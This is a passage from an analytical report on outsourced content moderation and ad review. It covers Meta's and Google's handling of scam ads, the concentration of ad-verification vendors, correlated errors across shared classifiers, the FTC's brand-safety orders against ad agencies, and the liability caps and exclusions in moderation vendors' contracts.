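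Meta had evidence that stricter enforcement worked. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned ads from 19 percent to 9 percent of Meta's Chinese revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 percent. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

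Meta also treated repeat offenders differently depending on how much they spent. A small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" received more than 500 strikes and stayed open.

### Honest advertisers caught by mistake

Google admits it sometimes suspends legitimate advertisers. It says in *We’ve significantly improved the accuracy of advertiser account suspensions* that it has cut wrongful suspensions by over 80 percent and resolves 99 percent of appeals within 24 hours. It doesn't say how many suspensions were wrong before or after the reduction, or how often appeals succeed.

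The missing starting error rate matters because Google suspends so many accounts. It suspended 12.7 million advertiser accounts in 2023, 39.2 million in 2024 and 24.9 million in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Google's 2025 ads safety report* (2026). If 1 percent of the 2024 suspensions were mistakes, an 80 percent cut would leave about 78,000 wrongful suspensions a year. If 10 percent were mistakes, it would leave about 784,000. Total suspensions may have fallen in 2025 because Google's Gemini models now target bad accounts more precisely, as Google says, or because a higher threshold for suspension lets more scammers stay.

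Rejections of single ads are even harder to assess. Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* (2026) counts 8.3 billion ads blocked or removed, 602 million of them for breaking the rules most closely associated with scams. Most of the rest had other faults, such as misusing a trademark or breaking Google's rules on personalised advertising. Under its healthcare rules alone, Google blocked or removed 87.8 million ads and restricted where or to whom another 119.3 million could appear. Either total could include lawful ads, such as a clinic's, but the report doesn't estimate how many of these decisions were wrong.

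Google says it stopped over 99 percent of rule-breaking ads before anyone saw them, but that is a share of the 8.3 billion ads it eventually caught, so it excludes any that Google never detected. Meta says it took down 92 percent of the scam ads it removed in 2025 before anyone reported them, but this figure also excludes scam ads that Meta never removed.

### What language models would change in ad review

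Meta's plan to replace human reviewers with language models covers ads as well as posts. Hutchinson and MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) both describe a plan for the models to review most ads by the end of 2026, but Meta has not published a separate target for ads.

Software already did most of the first checks on ads, so the plan mainly affects the doubtful cases that used to go to a person. Losing human review would matter most to advertisers who appeal. Meta has said people will still play a key role in appeals against disabled accounts, but its examples don't include appeals against individual rejected ads.

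Language models should be better than older software at comparing an ad with its landing page. Meta describes one that recognised a fake sporting goods store from the combination of a real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. In a broader test, the system reduced views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7 percent. If it had the same effect on the 15 billion scam ads a day in the 2024 estimate, nearly 14 billion would remain. In October, MediaPost's *Meta: We're Using AI To Fight Child Sex Abuse Ads* (2026) reported that Meta was using a new model to find ads that look harmless but appear to lead people to illegal content.

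A model trained to suspect harmless-looking ads could easily flag ads that really are harmless. Meta's 7 percent figure counts only views of bad ads, so it doesn't show how many honest advertisers the system rejected. Meta's comparison of its models with human reviewers doesn't show this either, because it doesn't separate ads from posts.

### Who profits from an approved ad

A platform loses very little when it removes an ordinary post, but it gives up revenue when it rejects an ad. If it approves a scam ad, it keeps the payment and the victim bears the loss. In one case, the FBI seized $214 million from the promoters of a stock fraud who had used Facebook and Instagram ads to find victims. A vendor that reviews ads for a platform works under the same pressure if the platform sets the vendor's targets and decides how many honest advertisers it is willing to lose.

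Fines could correct this if they were large enough. According to a Meta document from November 2024, scam ads with "higher legal risk" earned the company $3.5 billion every six months. In another document, Meta anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion. Identity checks could catch more scammers without banning every doubtful advertiser. Meta estimated that checking all its advertisers would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking some of them could cost it up to 4.8 percent of its revenue. It decided to check them only where the law required it. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other tools. Consultants hired by Meta found that some scammers were using AI to make fake documents, which can get them past the checks.

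Platforms have commercial reasons to remove scams, because users and honest advertisers dislike them. Google also earns its money from ads, but it began moving towards verifying every advertiser in 2020 and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90 percent. Meta staff concluded in April 2025 that scams were easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google.

Taiwan threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for each scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines could exceed all its profits in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply. Its tests found that verifying advertisers immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29 percent in the markets that required it, but its software then showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries, where the advertisers didn't have to prove who they were.

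## Few suppliers, shared lists and repeated errors

An advertiser that Meta wrongly rejects can still try Google, because the two companies run separate checks. If both bought their checks from one vendor, both would probably reject the advertiser for the same reason. The risk of repeated errors therefore depends on how many independent vendors there are and whether customers can leave one that makes mistakes.

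### Ad verification after Oracle's exit

Until 2024, DoubleVerify and IAS competed with Moat, a major rival owned by the software company Oracle. Oracle announced that June that it was leaving the advertising business, and it shut Moat down at the end of September. Pepsi, Ulta Beauty and AB InBev had already moved to DoubleVerify by August, according to AdExchanger's *IAS Is Battling DV For Moat’s Soon-To-Be-Former Business*. DoubleVerify's chief executive, Mark Zagorski, later told investors that the company had won 70 percent of the Moat advertisers' contracts it competed for, AdExchanger reported. That figure leaves out customers that didn't ask DoubleVerify for a bid, so it isn't a market share, but it suggests that much of Moat's business went to a company that was already one of the largest.

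Both of the remaining leaders have since changed owners. The private equity firm Novacap bought IAS in December 2025 at a valuation of about $1.9 billion, according to Integral Ad Science's *IAS Announces Completion of Acquisition by Novacap* (2025). In August 2026, Nielsen, best known for measuring television audiences, agreed to buy DoubleVerify for $2.15 billion (MediaPost, *Nielsen To Buy DoubleVerify For $2.15B*, 2026). The sale closed by early December, and DoubleVerify will keep its name and operate separately from Nielsen's other businesses, afaqs! reported in *Nielsen completes acquisition of ad verification firm DoubleVerify* (2026).

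Neither purchase reduced the number of competitors, because neither buyer was a rival verification company. But Nielsen's chief executive said the combined business would serve distributors and rights holders as well as advertisers. In the third quarter of 2026, DoubleVerify earned only about 9 percent of its revenue from companies that sell advertising space. Its new parent has closer ties to such companies, so DoubleVerify's ratings now affect some of its own group's customers.

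The two companies still seem to compete on price. In the first nine months of 2026, DoubleVerify measured 11 percent more ads than a year earlier, but its average fee per thousand fell by 4 percent, according to Rijo. A company with no serious rivals would have less reason to accept lower fees, although the average may also have fallen because customers moved to cheaper products. Competition on accuracy is much harder to see, because an advertiser would have to check thousands of pages by hand to compare the two companies' error rates.

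The sales also reduce what outsiders can learn about the market. Adalytics used the companies' financial filings to find out how much they earned from publishers. DoubleVerify planned to stop publishing its accounts once its sale closed, and IAS is now private.

### What it costs to change vendors

After Oracle's announcement, Moat's customers had less than four months to choose a replacement. An article reposted by Zefr, which sells brand-safety services, described a choice between established vendors that could take over quickly and challengers that might need longer to integrate. Such a short deadline favours the largest vendors, even if a smaller one is more accurate.

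A marketplace has similar trouble replacing a classifier. It has to connect the new software to its upload system, match the vendor's categories to its own rules and choose thresholds that suit the new model's scores. It should also run both classifiers on the same posts for a while, which means paying two vendors. After the change, it may not be able to compare this year's error rate with last year's.

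Switching costs matter to affected parties because the marketplace weighs them only against its own losses. Suppose a better classifier would prevent 2,000 wrongful account closures a year, and the marketplace earns $40 a year from each seller. Switching would bring in an extra $80,000 a year. If it costs $300,000, the marketplace would need almost four years to recover the money and may reasonably decide not to switch. But if each closure costs the seller $1,500, sellers lose $3 million each year the marketplace waits.

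Vendors can also force customers to switch by closing a product. Jigsaw's closure of Perspective puts websites that relied on its toxicity scores in much the same position as Moat's customers. They have to find and test another model, even if they were satisfied with the old one.

### Outsourcing firms depend on the platforms

With human reviewers, the vendor is often the more dependent party. TaskUs reported in its 2021 IPO prospectus that about a third of its 2020 revenue came from Facebook. Facebook used several other outsourcing firms, so it could replace TaskUs much more easily than TaskUs could replace Facebook.

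Losing such a customer can wipe out a firm's profits. For example, a firm with $100 million in revenue and $90 million in costs might get $33 million of that revenue from one platform. If the platform leaves and the firm can cut only $23 million of its costs in the first year, its revenue and costs will both be $67 million. Meta's plan to replace reviewers with AI makes losing a customer of this size a realistic prospect.

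Reviewers at a firm in this position may be the first to notice that the platform's rules are bad or its productivity targets too high, but the firm has little reason to tell the platform, which could move the work to a firm that complains less. Having many outsourcing firms doesn't guarantee varied judgments, because they all apply the same platform's instructions.

### Lists and models behind different brands

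Shared hash lists come from a small number of organisations, partly by design. Few organisations can lawfully collect and examine child abuse images, and a platform gains more from one large list than from several small ones.

Shared models are harder to spot. Two vendors may sell classifiers under different names but rent the same general-purpose model from one AI company. A marketplace that hires the second vendor to check the first would then be using the same model twice, with a different prompt. The change of prompt may correct some errors, but it won't help if the model can't distinguish a lead sinker from a bullet. To find out whether the second check is independent, the marketplace has to ask each vendor which model it uses and test both classifiers on the same difficult photos.

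### Five platforms and one classifier

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many organisations rely on the same algorithm. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole crop if every plant is the same variety.

Suppose a seller posts a harmless photo on five platforms, each of which wrongly flags 1 percent of such photos. If the five systems make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five flag the photo is 0.01 to the fifth power, or one in ten billion. If the platforms share one system and one threshold, the chance is one in a hundred.

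Real systems usually fall between these extremes, because some photos are hard for any model. Suppose one photo in 1,000 looks so much like ammunition that each of five separately built classifiers has a 50 percent chance of flagging it. Each platform's overall error rate is still 1 percent. All five classifiers will then flag about one photo in 32,000, over 300,000 times as many as if their errors were independent.

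| Systems | Photos wrongly flagged on at least one platform | Photos wrongly flagged on all five |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent classifiers | about 490,000 | 0.001 on average |
| Five separate classifiers that find the same photos hard | about 476,000 | about 310 |
| One shared classifier | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Every row has 500,000 wrong flags in total. The shared classifier harms far fewer sellers, but the ones it harms have nowhere else to sell. An average error rate can't show this difference, since each platform would report 1 percent in all three cases.

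Using different thresholds only partly prevents repeated errors. If the five platforms share a classifier but choose thresholds between 0.80 and 0.98, a harmless photo that scores 0.85 may stay up on four of them, but all five will remove one that scores 0.99.

### How far real systems' errors coincide

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared commercial AI services from different companies for classifying text, speech and images. Every available service misclassified some of the same inputs, and this happened more often than the individual error rates would predict. When a service improved, it rarely fixed the cases that all its competitors also got wrong. People whom every service misclassifies, and who therefore most need an alternative, may benefit least when services improve.

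Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The 60 percent figure doesn't apply to moderation, where a model usually chooses between only two answers, so two models that misjudge the same post always agree. But the finding about accurate models suggests that platforms may not get independent opinions by buying the best model from each of several companies.

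In an audit by Hartmann and colleagues, five moderation services wrongly flagged between 41 and 77 percent of the harmless posts in HateXplain, a hate speech dataset. If their errors were independent, all five would have flagged the same 3.6 percent of harmless posts. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, that figure would be 41 percent. The true figure is probably well above 3.6 percent, because the audit found that replacing "straight" with "gay" raised the average score across the services. Services that use different models can still make the same errors if they train on similar data.

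### The case for a shared system

A shared system can be more accurate than five separate ones because it has more funding and more examples to learn from. Whether the greater accuracy makes up for repeating the same errors across platforms depends on how much worse it is for a user to be shut out everywhere than to lose one platform.

In the example above, five independent classifiers that each make 1 percent errors cause harm equal to about 0.05 × h per photo, where h is the harm of losing one platform. A shared classifier with error rate e causes harm of e × H, where H is the harm of losing all five. The shared classifier does less damage if:

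e < 0.05 × h ÷ H

If losing all five platforms is five times as bad as losing one, the shared system only has to improve on the 1 percent error rate. If it is 25 times as bad, because the seller goes out of business, the error rate has to be below 0.2 percent. That may be achievable for a well-kept hash list, but it looks much harder for hate speech.

Sharing a more accurate system can still leave the organisations that use it worse off. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan used a mathematical model of companies competing for the same applicants to prove that the overall quality of hiring can fall when every company adopts one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each company's own judgment. The result doesn't apply directly to moderation because, unlike employers hiring an applicant, several platforms can accept the same seller.

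A shared system is also easier to repair. When the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children removed 59 doubtful entries from its hash list, the correction reached every platform that updated its copy. If the platforms had kept separate lists, each list would have needed its own correction.

But someone has to notice the error first, which is easier when platforms use separate systems. If four marketplaces accept a photo and the fifth rejects it, the fifth has a reason to look again. If all five reject it, each may take the others' decisions as confirmation, without knowing they all came from the same model. A vendor could counter this by looking for patterns in successful appeals across its customers, if they agreed to share those records and the vendor wanted to find its own mistakes.

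### A common standard for advertising agencies

Separate companies can also reach the same decisions because they follow the same written standard. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the largest advertising agencies of breaking antitrust law by agreeing on a shared standard for what was unfit to carry ads.

Agencies plan campaigns and buy advertising space for brands. In 2023, the six biggest agency groups handled about $81 billion of the $155 billion in US media billings, or 52 percent, according to the FTC's *Complaint* (2026). The six were Omnicom, Interpublic (IPG), WPP, Publicis, Dentsu and Havas. A website that all six avoided could lose a large part of its potential advertising income, although the 52 percent covers every kind of media and doesn't measure the loss to any one site.

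The FTC traces the agreement to April 2018, when the six formed the Advertiser Protection Bureau within their trade association, the 4As. An executive of the association said at the time that agencies "have to put competition aside" on safety. That September, the bureau published the floor and risk tiers that GARM, the advertisers' alliance, adapted for its 2020 framework. Advertisers could choose among the tiers, but the floor was meant to be the same for everyone.

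The FTC objects mainly to how the agencies treated news and politics. It alleges that in July 2020 the bureau circulated proposals to widen the floor and the high-risk tier on subjects such as abortion, gun control and immigration, to keep money from publishers with disfavoured views. It isn't clear from the subjects alone which side would have lost money. GARM added "misinformation" to the floor in June 2022, after almost two years of discussion.

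The FTC makes a more specific allegation, that GARM's leader tried to widen the definition of misinformation to deny advertising revenue to Breitbart, a conservative news site. In November 2021, he suggested extending the definition to "willfully misleading" content, and gave Breitbart's selective use of facts as an example of why this was necessary. The quoted message shows that he had Breitbart in mind, but he could have cited the site as an example without intending the change to punish it.

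According to the FTC, conservative publishers' ad sales fell sharply around the time these changes took effect. The timing alone doesn't establish the cause, because advertisers may have had their own reasons to leave. But the agencies knew that broad exclusions caused harm. In 2021, the head of the 4As warned advertisers that by narrowing where they bought space, "you're hurting publishers and journalists", PPC Land reported.

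The antitrust argument rests on the premise that agencies should compete to offer advertisers better, cheaper or more precise ways to avoid unsuitable pages, and that a common floor gave them less reason to do so. It doesn't depend on whether the excluded articles were accurate. In an exchange in late 2019, Publicis executives planned a brand-safety guide with "a lot more action" than WPP's and wanted to keep it from the public. The FTC treats this as proof that agencies knew they competed on brand safety, but it can also support the other side, because it shows that they were still competing more than a year after they had agreed on the floor.

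GARM closed in August 2024. Four days later, WPP's media-buying company GroupM told business partners that it would keep following GARM's standards, according to PPC Land. The closure didn't remove GARM's categories from contracts or vendors' software.

### What the orders forbid

The FTC first imposed limits on Omnicom and IPG in September 2025, as a condition of letting them merge. On April 15, 2026, the FTC and eight states sued WPP, Publicis and Dentsu and announced settlements with all three that day. The FTC reports that a federal court later approved the settlement orders. The commission sued Havas on June 30 and settled with it on similar terms (FTC, 2026), and the court approved that order too. All six groups, now five companies since Omnicom absorbed IPG, are under FTC orders.

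The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the terms and binds WPP's American media-buying business for 10 years. It restricts decisions based on political or ideological viewpoints, including judgments that a news report is "misinformation". It also covers journalistic standards set by an outside party and commitments to diversity, equity and inclusion.

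| Practice | Under the WPP order |
|---|---|
| Agreeing with a rival agency to limit purchases from a publisher because of its news or political commentary | Forbidden |
| Applying a list of "misinformation" sites to clients that did not ask for it | Forbidden |
| Applying such a list because an advertiser expressly asked for it | Allowed |
| Offering that advertiser's list to another client | Forbidden |
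| Avoiding fraudulent content without being asked | Allowed |

An advertiser can therefore still refuse to appear on a news site for any reason, but WPP can't make that choice for it. The advertiser can tell WPP to use NewsGuard's ratings, or give WPP a list of conservative or left-wing sites to avoid.

WPP also has to pay a monitor for five years and send the FTC annual compliance reports. The reports must state how many times each publisher appears on exclusion lists that clients requested based on political ideology. WPP admitted no wrongdoing, and because all the agencies settled, no court has decided whether the FTC's account is true.

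In *The FTC’s Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger*, the advocacy group Public Knowledge argues that the earlier order rests on a misunderstanding of how media buying works. The group says that advertisers approve the plans agencies recommend and that their contracts give them control over brand safety. It concludes that thousands of separate advertisers decide where ads run, and that there is no boycott for the order to stop. It also expects the reports on exclusion lists to expose clients to political attacks.

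The objection about who decides has some merit, but the 2026 complaint contains evidence against it. In June 2020, WPP wrote that the floor must "be observed, avoided and acted on" even though advertisers could choose their own risk above it. That reads like a rule WPP applied whether or not a client had asked for it. Public Knowledge also objected that the case against Omnicom relied on reports by Republican politicians and on Elon Musk's lawsuits. That criticism is weaker now because the 2026 complaint quotes many of the agencies' own messages.

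Its strongest point may be that the FTC's order contained nothing on fees, discounts or jobs, even though Omnicom was buying a direct competitor and promising $750 million in cost savings. The order stopped Omnicom from coordinating with outsiders on political content but allowed some 1,500 agencies within the company to coordinate with each other.

### NewsGuard's denial and lawsuit

Two organisations that the FTC did not sue feature prominently in the complaint. NewsGuard rates the reliability of news sites and sells advertisers lists of sites to avoid. The Global Disinformation Index, which the FTC calls an activist group, also tried to cut off advertising to sites it considered sources of disinformation. According to the FTC, such firms used the misinformation label to promote defunding disfavoured political views.

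In early 2022, IPG told rival agencies that it used NewsGuard to avoid any news source with a failing score, and Publicis said it would advise clients to consider doing the same. If several agencies use the same rater, an unfair rating costs the publisher money at all of them. An error in a shared classifier would have the same effect.

NewsGuard denies that its ratings are political. Its journalists score sites out of 100 on nine published criteria, such as whether a site corrects errors and discloses who owns it. NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) points out that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC and the conservative Daily Caller higher than the liberal Daily Kos. These pairs show the ratings don't always favour the left, but NewsGuard chose the pairs, so they can't rule out a smaller average bias. Consortium News, a left-leaning site with low ratings,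 also sued NewsGuard and lost.

NewsGuard gives publishers more opportunity to respond than the page-rating vendors do. It contacts a site before publishing a rating, explains the score and includes the site's response. It says more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices as a result. The local newspaper gets no such contact, explanation or right of reply when a classifier puts its swan article in the ammunition category.

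NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, told MediaPost in April that the company didn't work with the agencies that were settling. His statement is consistent with the 2022 messages. IPG wasn't one of those agencies, and Publicis may have recommended NewsGuard without being a customer, or may have stopped using it. Crovitz blamed the FTC's interest on lobbying by Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a much lower rating than Fox News. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), a commentary on the case, makes the same argument.

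In May 2025, the FTC demanded documents covering almost all of NewsGuard's work since its founding. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then sued the agency in February 2026. It argues that the demand and the FTC's Omnicom order violate the First Amendment because they punish it for its opinions. The order bars Omnicom from relying on outside journalistic standards unless a client asks. NewsGuard's product closely fits that description, although the order doesn't name the company.

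The FTC dropped the demand in April, saying its settlements with the three agencies had resolved the issue, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard* gives the same explanation. NewsGuard replied that the settlements made matters worse by closing more agencies to it. The judge refused to suspend the Omnicom condition, finding that NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm, but allowed it to ask again.

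NewsGuard appealed, and its lawyer argued the case on October 6 (MediaPost, *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition*, 2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges pressed him on what harm the FTC had caused. The harm could be hard to prove, because an ad agency that stops recommending NewsGuard doesn't have to give a reason.

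### X's lawsuit against advertisers

Musk's company X made a similar accusation in a 2024 lawsuit against the World Federation of Advertisers, which had founded GARM, and companies including Mars, CVS Health and Colgate-Palmolive, alleging that they had organised an illegal boycott. GARM closed within days of the filing. The trial judge, Jane Boyle, dismissed the case on March 26, 2026 (Reuters, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott*, 2026). She held that even if X's allegations were true, the company had "not stated an antitrust injury" (MediaPost, *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*).

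A private company that sues under antitrust law has to show that a loss of competition harmed it, not just that it lost customers, and advertisers are normally free to take their money elsewhere. A similar suit by the video platform Rumble against the federation, WPP and others had failed in January, partly because Rumble had sued in the wrong court, according to JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit*.

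The ruling against X doesn't show that the FTC would have lost. X complained as a seller of advertising space, whereas the FTC's main theory is that agencies stopped competing with each other and gave advertisers a worse service. The FTC also doesn't have to prove that it was injured itself. But Boyle's decision came three weeks before the agencies settled, so they had some reason to think a court might be sceptical of boycott claims. They may have settled because a long fight with a regulator would have cost more than an order that let their clients keep choosing.

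X settled with the federation in July (Holt, 2026, *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute*). X is still trying to revive its claims against 10 advertisers (MediaPost, 2026, *Musk Urges Court To Revive 'Brazen' Suit Against 10 Advertisers*), and the Justice Department supports that effort (MediaPost, 2026, *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers*). The advertisers told the appeals court that X sued only because it had lost customers to competitors after Musk bought the company (Law360, *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*).

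### Uniform decisions without an agreement

The FTC's orders apply to agencies, not to DoubleVerify or IAS. If a thousand advertisers separately choose the same vendor and leave its settings unchanged, a newspaper can lose all of them because of one wrong rating. US antitrust law generally allows competitors to make the same choice as long as they haven't agreed with one another to do so.

The orders could even make this more common. NewsGuard cites an industry estimate that the average automated campaign runs on 44,000 websites, far more than a small advertiser can review. The advertiser's agency can no longer apply a political or "misinformation" list by default, or offer it another client's. An advertiser that still wants such a list has to write its own or ask for a vendor's, which is much less work.

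## What contracts make a vendor answer for

The contract for a vendor's ratings or classifier determines how much of the cost of a mistake the vendor bears. Several vendors publish their standard terms, but large customers can often negotiate their own. Under Hive's *Terms of Use* (2025), a separate agreement prevails wherever the two conflict. The published terms therefore show what a small marketplace is likely to get and where a vendor starts when negotiating with a bigger one.

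### What software vendors promise

A service level is a measurable promise, usually with a penalty for missing it. Checkstep, a British moderation company, promises in its *Terms of Service* that its software will be available 99.99 percent of the time, which allows about four minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If Checkstep misses the target, it takes 10 percent off the customer's next invoice, or 25 percent if the software is down for more than about seven hours. These credits cover only availability, so the customer gets none for classifier errors, such as misclassifying fishing weights as bullets.

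Checkstep promises to work with "reasonable skill and care", so a customer might have a claim if the company released an update without testing it. But it supplies the software "as is" and doesn't promise that it will be free of errors or meet the customer's needs. Sightengine, a French company that checks images and video, disclaims the accuracy of its moderation results and calls them "advisory only" in its *Terms of Service* (2026). Hive advises customers "to refrain from relying on Hive Services", although a platform that acts on a classifier's scores is relying on it.

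Brand-safety vendors write their contracts just as carefully. The January 2024 version of DoubleVerify's *Main Services Agreement* contains no promise about the truth or accuracy of the company's product, and it gives clients only 30 days from the invoice date to dispute a fee. An advertiser that learned from Adalytics that it had paid for filtering on pages full of racial slurs would usually have learned too late to object. According to Integral Ad Science's *Description of IAS Solutions*, the company rates pages on "criteria designated by IAS", which makes it hard for a client to argue that a wrong rating broke the contract.

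### How customers score outsourced reviewers

Outsourcing firms accept quality targets. TaskUs told investors in its annual report for 2025 that many of its contracts set service levels and quality requirements, and that real or perceived errors by its employees could cost it revenue. It doesn't disclose the targets. Google publishes a standard contract for outside contractors, the *Inbound Services Agreement*, but any accuracy target would normally be in the separate statement of work that specifies the services for each job.

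Accuracy under these contracts usually means the share of sampled decisions on which the vendor agrees with the customer's quality reviewer, who judges the same cases under the same instructions. The vendor may also run its own checks. Older TaskUs annual reports, archived by Docoh, describe an internal team that continuously reviews moderators' decisions and uses the results in coaching.

Suppose the target is 95 percent and the platform samples 400 decisions a month. A firm passes if the quality reviewer agrees with at least 380 of them. With a sample that small, a firm whose true agreement rate is 94 percent will still pass about one month in four. As with classifiers, a moderator who approves everything can score well if few posts in the queue break a rule.

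A larger sample would fix the first problem, and separate scores for removals and approvals would fix the second, but neither helps if the rule itself is wrong. If the marketplace's instructions tell reviewers to treat any small, rounded piece of metal as ammunition, a reviewer who closes the tackle seller's account has followed them, and the quality reviewer will mark the decision as accurate. A reviewer who recognised the sinkers and left the listing up would lower the firm's score. The firm could therefore meet its 95 percent target even if it wrongly closed every tackle shop on the site.

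Losing a client is the penalty outsourcing firms have most reason to fear. TaskUs's contracts typically last one to three years, and some clients can leave without giving a reason. The company's largest client supplied 26 percent of its revenue in 2025. Sama, which used to moderate Facebook content in Kenya and later labelled data for Meta's AI, announced mass layoffs after Meta ended a major contract, according to AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). But the threat of termination is a poor incentive for accuracy, because clients also leave for unrelated reasons. TaskUs lists several, including lower prices elsewhere, automation and decisions to bring work in-house.

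### Caps, exclusions and indemnities

When a vendor breaks its contract, three kinds of clause affect how much it pays. A cap sets the maximum. An exclusion rules out certain losses, even if they fall below the cap. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's costs if an outsider makes a claim against that party.

| Vendor | Cap on what it pays the customer | Outside claims the customer must cover |
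|---|---|---|
| Hive | $100 in total | Any related to the customer's use of the service |
| Sightengine | 12 months' fees | Any arising from the customer's use of the service |
| Checkstep | 12 months' fees | Those arising from the customer's use, unless Checkstep broke the contract or its software made a "manifest error" |
| DoubleVerify | 3 months' fees for the product concerned | Certain intellectual property and export control claims |

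The exclusions can matter more than the caps. All four vendors exclude indirect losses, and Checkstep, Sightengine and Hive also exclude lost profits. Checkstep adds "pure economic loss", or financial loss that doesn't result from injury or property damage. Nearly all of a marketplace's losses from a wrongful account closure fall under one of these exclusions. But courts don't always enforce such terms. English law, which governs Checkstep's contract, lets a court reject an unreasonable limit in a company's standard terms.

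The indemnities mostly protect the vendor. If a seller sued Sightengine over a closed account, the marketplace might have to pay Sightengine's legal costs and any damages. Only the customer gives Sightengine an indemnity, and Sightengine's liability cap doesn't apply to it, so the marketplace's liability could far exceed Sightengine's. DoubleVerify does indemnify its clients, but only for intellectual property claims and its own export control violations. If a newspaper brought a claim against an advertiser over a wrong rating, the advertiser would have to defend itself.

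Subcontracting creates another gap in the vendor's liability. Checkstep lists OpenAI, Google, Amazon and the moderation company Unitary among its suppliers, and accepts no liability for any "fraud, negligence or wilful default" on their part. If a supplier's model caused the tackle seller's closure, the marketplace's claim against Checkstep might fail, and the marketplace would have no contract with the model's maker.

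The seller has no claim under any of these contracts. DoubleVerify and Sightengine state that nobody outside the agreement has rights under it, and Checkstep opts out of a British statute that can let outsiders enforce a contract made for their benefit. If someone complains to Sightengine about a customer's content, the customer must tell them that the customer, "and not Sightengine", is the right party to deal with.

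### The audit clause in data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires contracts between controllers and processors to include an audit right. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. The UK has kept its own version of the regulation. *Who is the controller in our content moderation systems?*, from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an example in which the platform is the controller and the company that supplies its moderation tool is the processor.

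Article 28 of the GDPR requires a written contract between the controller and the processor. The processor must follow documented instructions, keep the data secure, get permission before passing it to a subcontractor, and delete or return it at the end. The processor must also give the controller the information needed to show that it has met these obligations, and allow audits and inspections by the controller or an auditor the controller appoints. Checkstep's contract allows one audit request a year, with reasonable notice and a confidentiality agreement.

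An auditor using this clause could find out who had access to the tackle seller's photo, where Checkstep stored it, and whether Checkstep deleted it on time. The article gives the auditor no clear right to know how often the classifier mistakes harmless objects for ammunition, which photos the vendor tested it on, or what changed in the last update.

A marketplace might argue that a vendor's enforcement errors breach its duty to follow instructions. In the ICO's example, the instructions include the content policies the tool must apply, and a vendor that goes outside its instructions becomes a controller for that use of the data. The argument could help if the vendor had substituted its own rule, but it is weaker if the classifier was given the right rule and applied it badly.

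Vendors sometimes write the customer's instructions themselves. Checkstep's standard terms state that the customer "instructs" it to use the customer's data for machine learning, unless the customer opts out by email. A customer that proves a breach may still recover little. DoubleVerify's data-processing terms, for example, apply the main contract's liability limits to any claim under them.

Customers that want to audit a vendor's accuracy have to negotiate that right separately. The law firm Morgan Lewis suggests in *Emerging Market Trend* (2023) that platforms may need to audit outside moderators continually, but it doesn't propose any wording. A useful clause would give the marketplace error rates for each category of its own listings, test results from before and after every update, and the records behind any disputed decision.

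Some vendors' terms also restrict what a customer can do with evidence it already has. Integral Ad Science forbids clients from sharing with third parties its lists of social media channels to avoid, so an advertiser can't show a video maker that her channel is on one. DoubleVerify's template *Main Services Agreement* (2023) barred clients from using the company's data to support public comments that disparaged it. The 2024 version omits this ban but still treats the data as confidential.

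### A bad update and 2,000 closed accounts

Suppose a marketplace pays a vendor $10,000 a month for its classifier. The vendor releases an update that raises the scores the classifier gives to small metal objects, and the marketplace's software closes 2,000 honest sellers' accounts. It takes a week to find the cause and reopen the accounts. Each seller would normally have sold $2,000 of goods that week for a $600 profit, and the marketplace would have earned a 10 percent commission. The marketplace also spends $50,000 on extra staff to handle the complaints.

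| Loss | Amount | Recoverable from the vendor under terms like Checkstep's |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' lost profits | $1,200,000 | Nothing |
| Marketplace's lost commission | $400,000 | Nothing, because lost profits are excluded |
| Marketplace's extra staff | $50,000 | Perhaps some, if the vendor broke the contract |

Even if the marketplace had negotiated away the exclusions, the 12-month cap would limit its recovery to $120,000, about 7 percent of the total loss of $1.65 million. A cap of three months' fees would lower that to $30,000, and Hive's public terms would lower it to $100. The vendor would owe no service credits because its software never went down.

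The marketplace might also struggle to prove a breach. Hive reserves the right to change its services "at any time and in any manner", so the update itself would be allowed. The vendor could also argue that the marketplace chose the threshold and decided to close accounts automatically.

The sellers receive nothing under the vendor's contract in any of these cases. Even if the marketplace recovered the full $120,000, the contract would not require it to pass the money on. If it did, each seller would get $60 towards a loss of $600.

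### Whether the caps are reasonable

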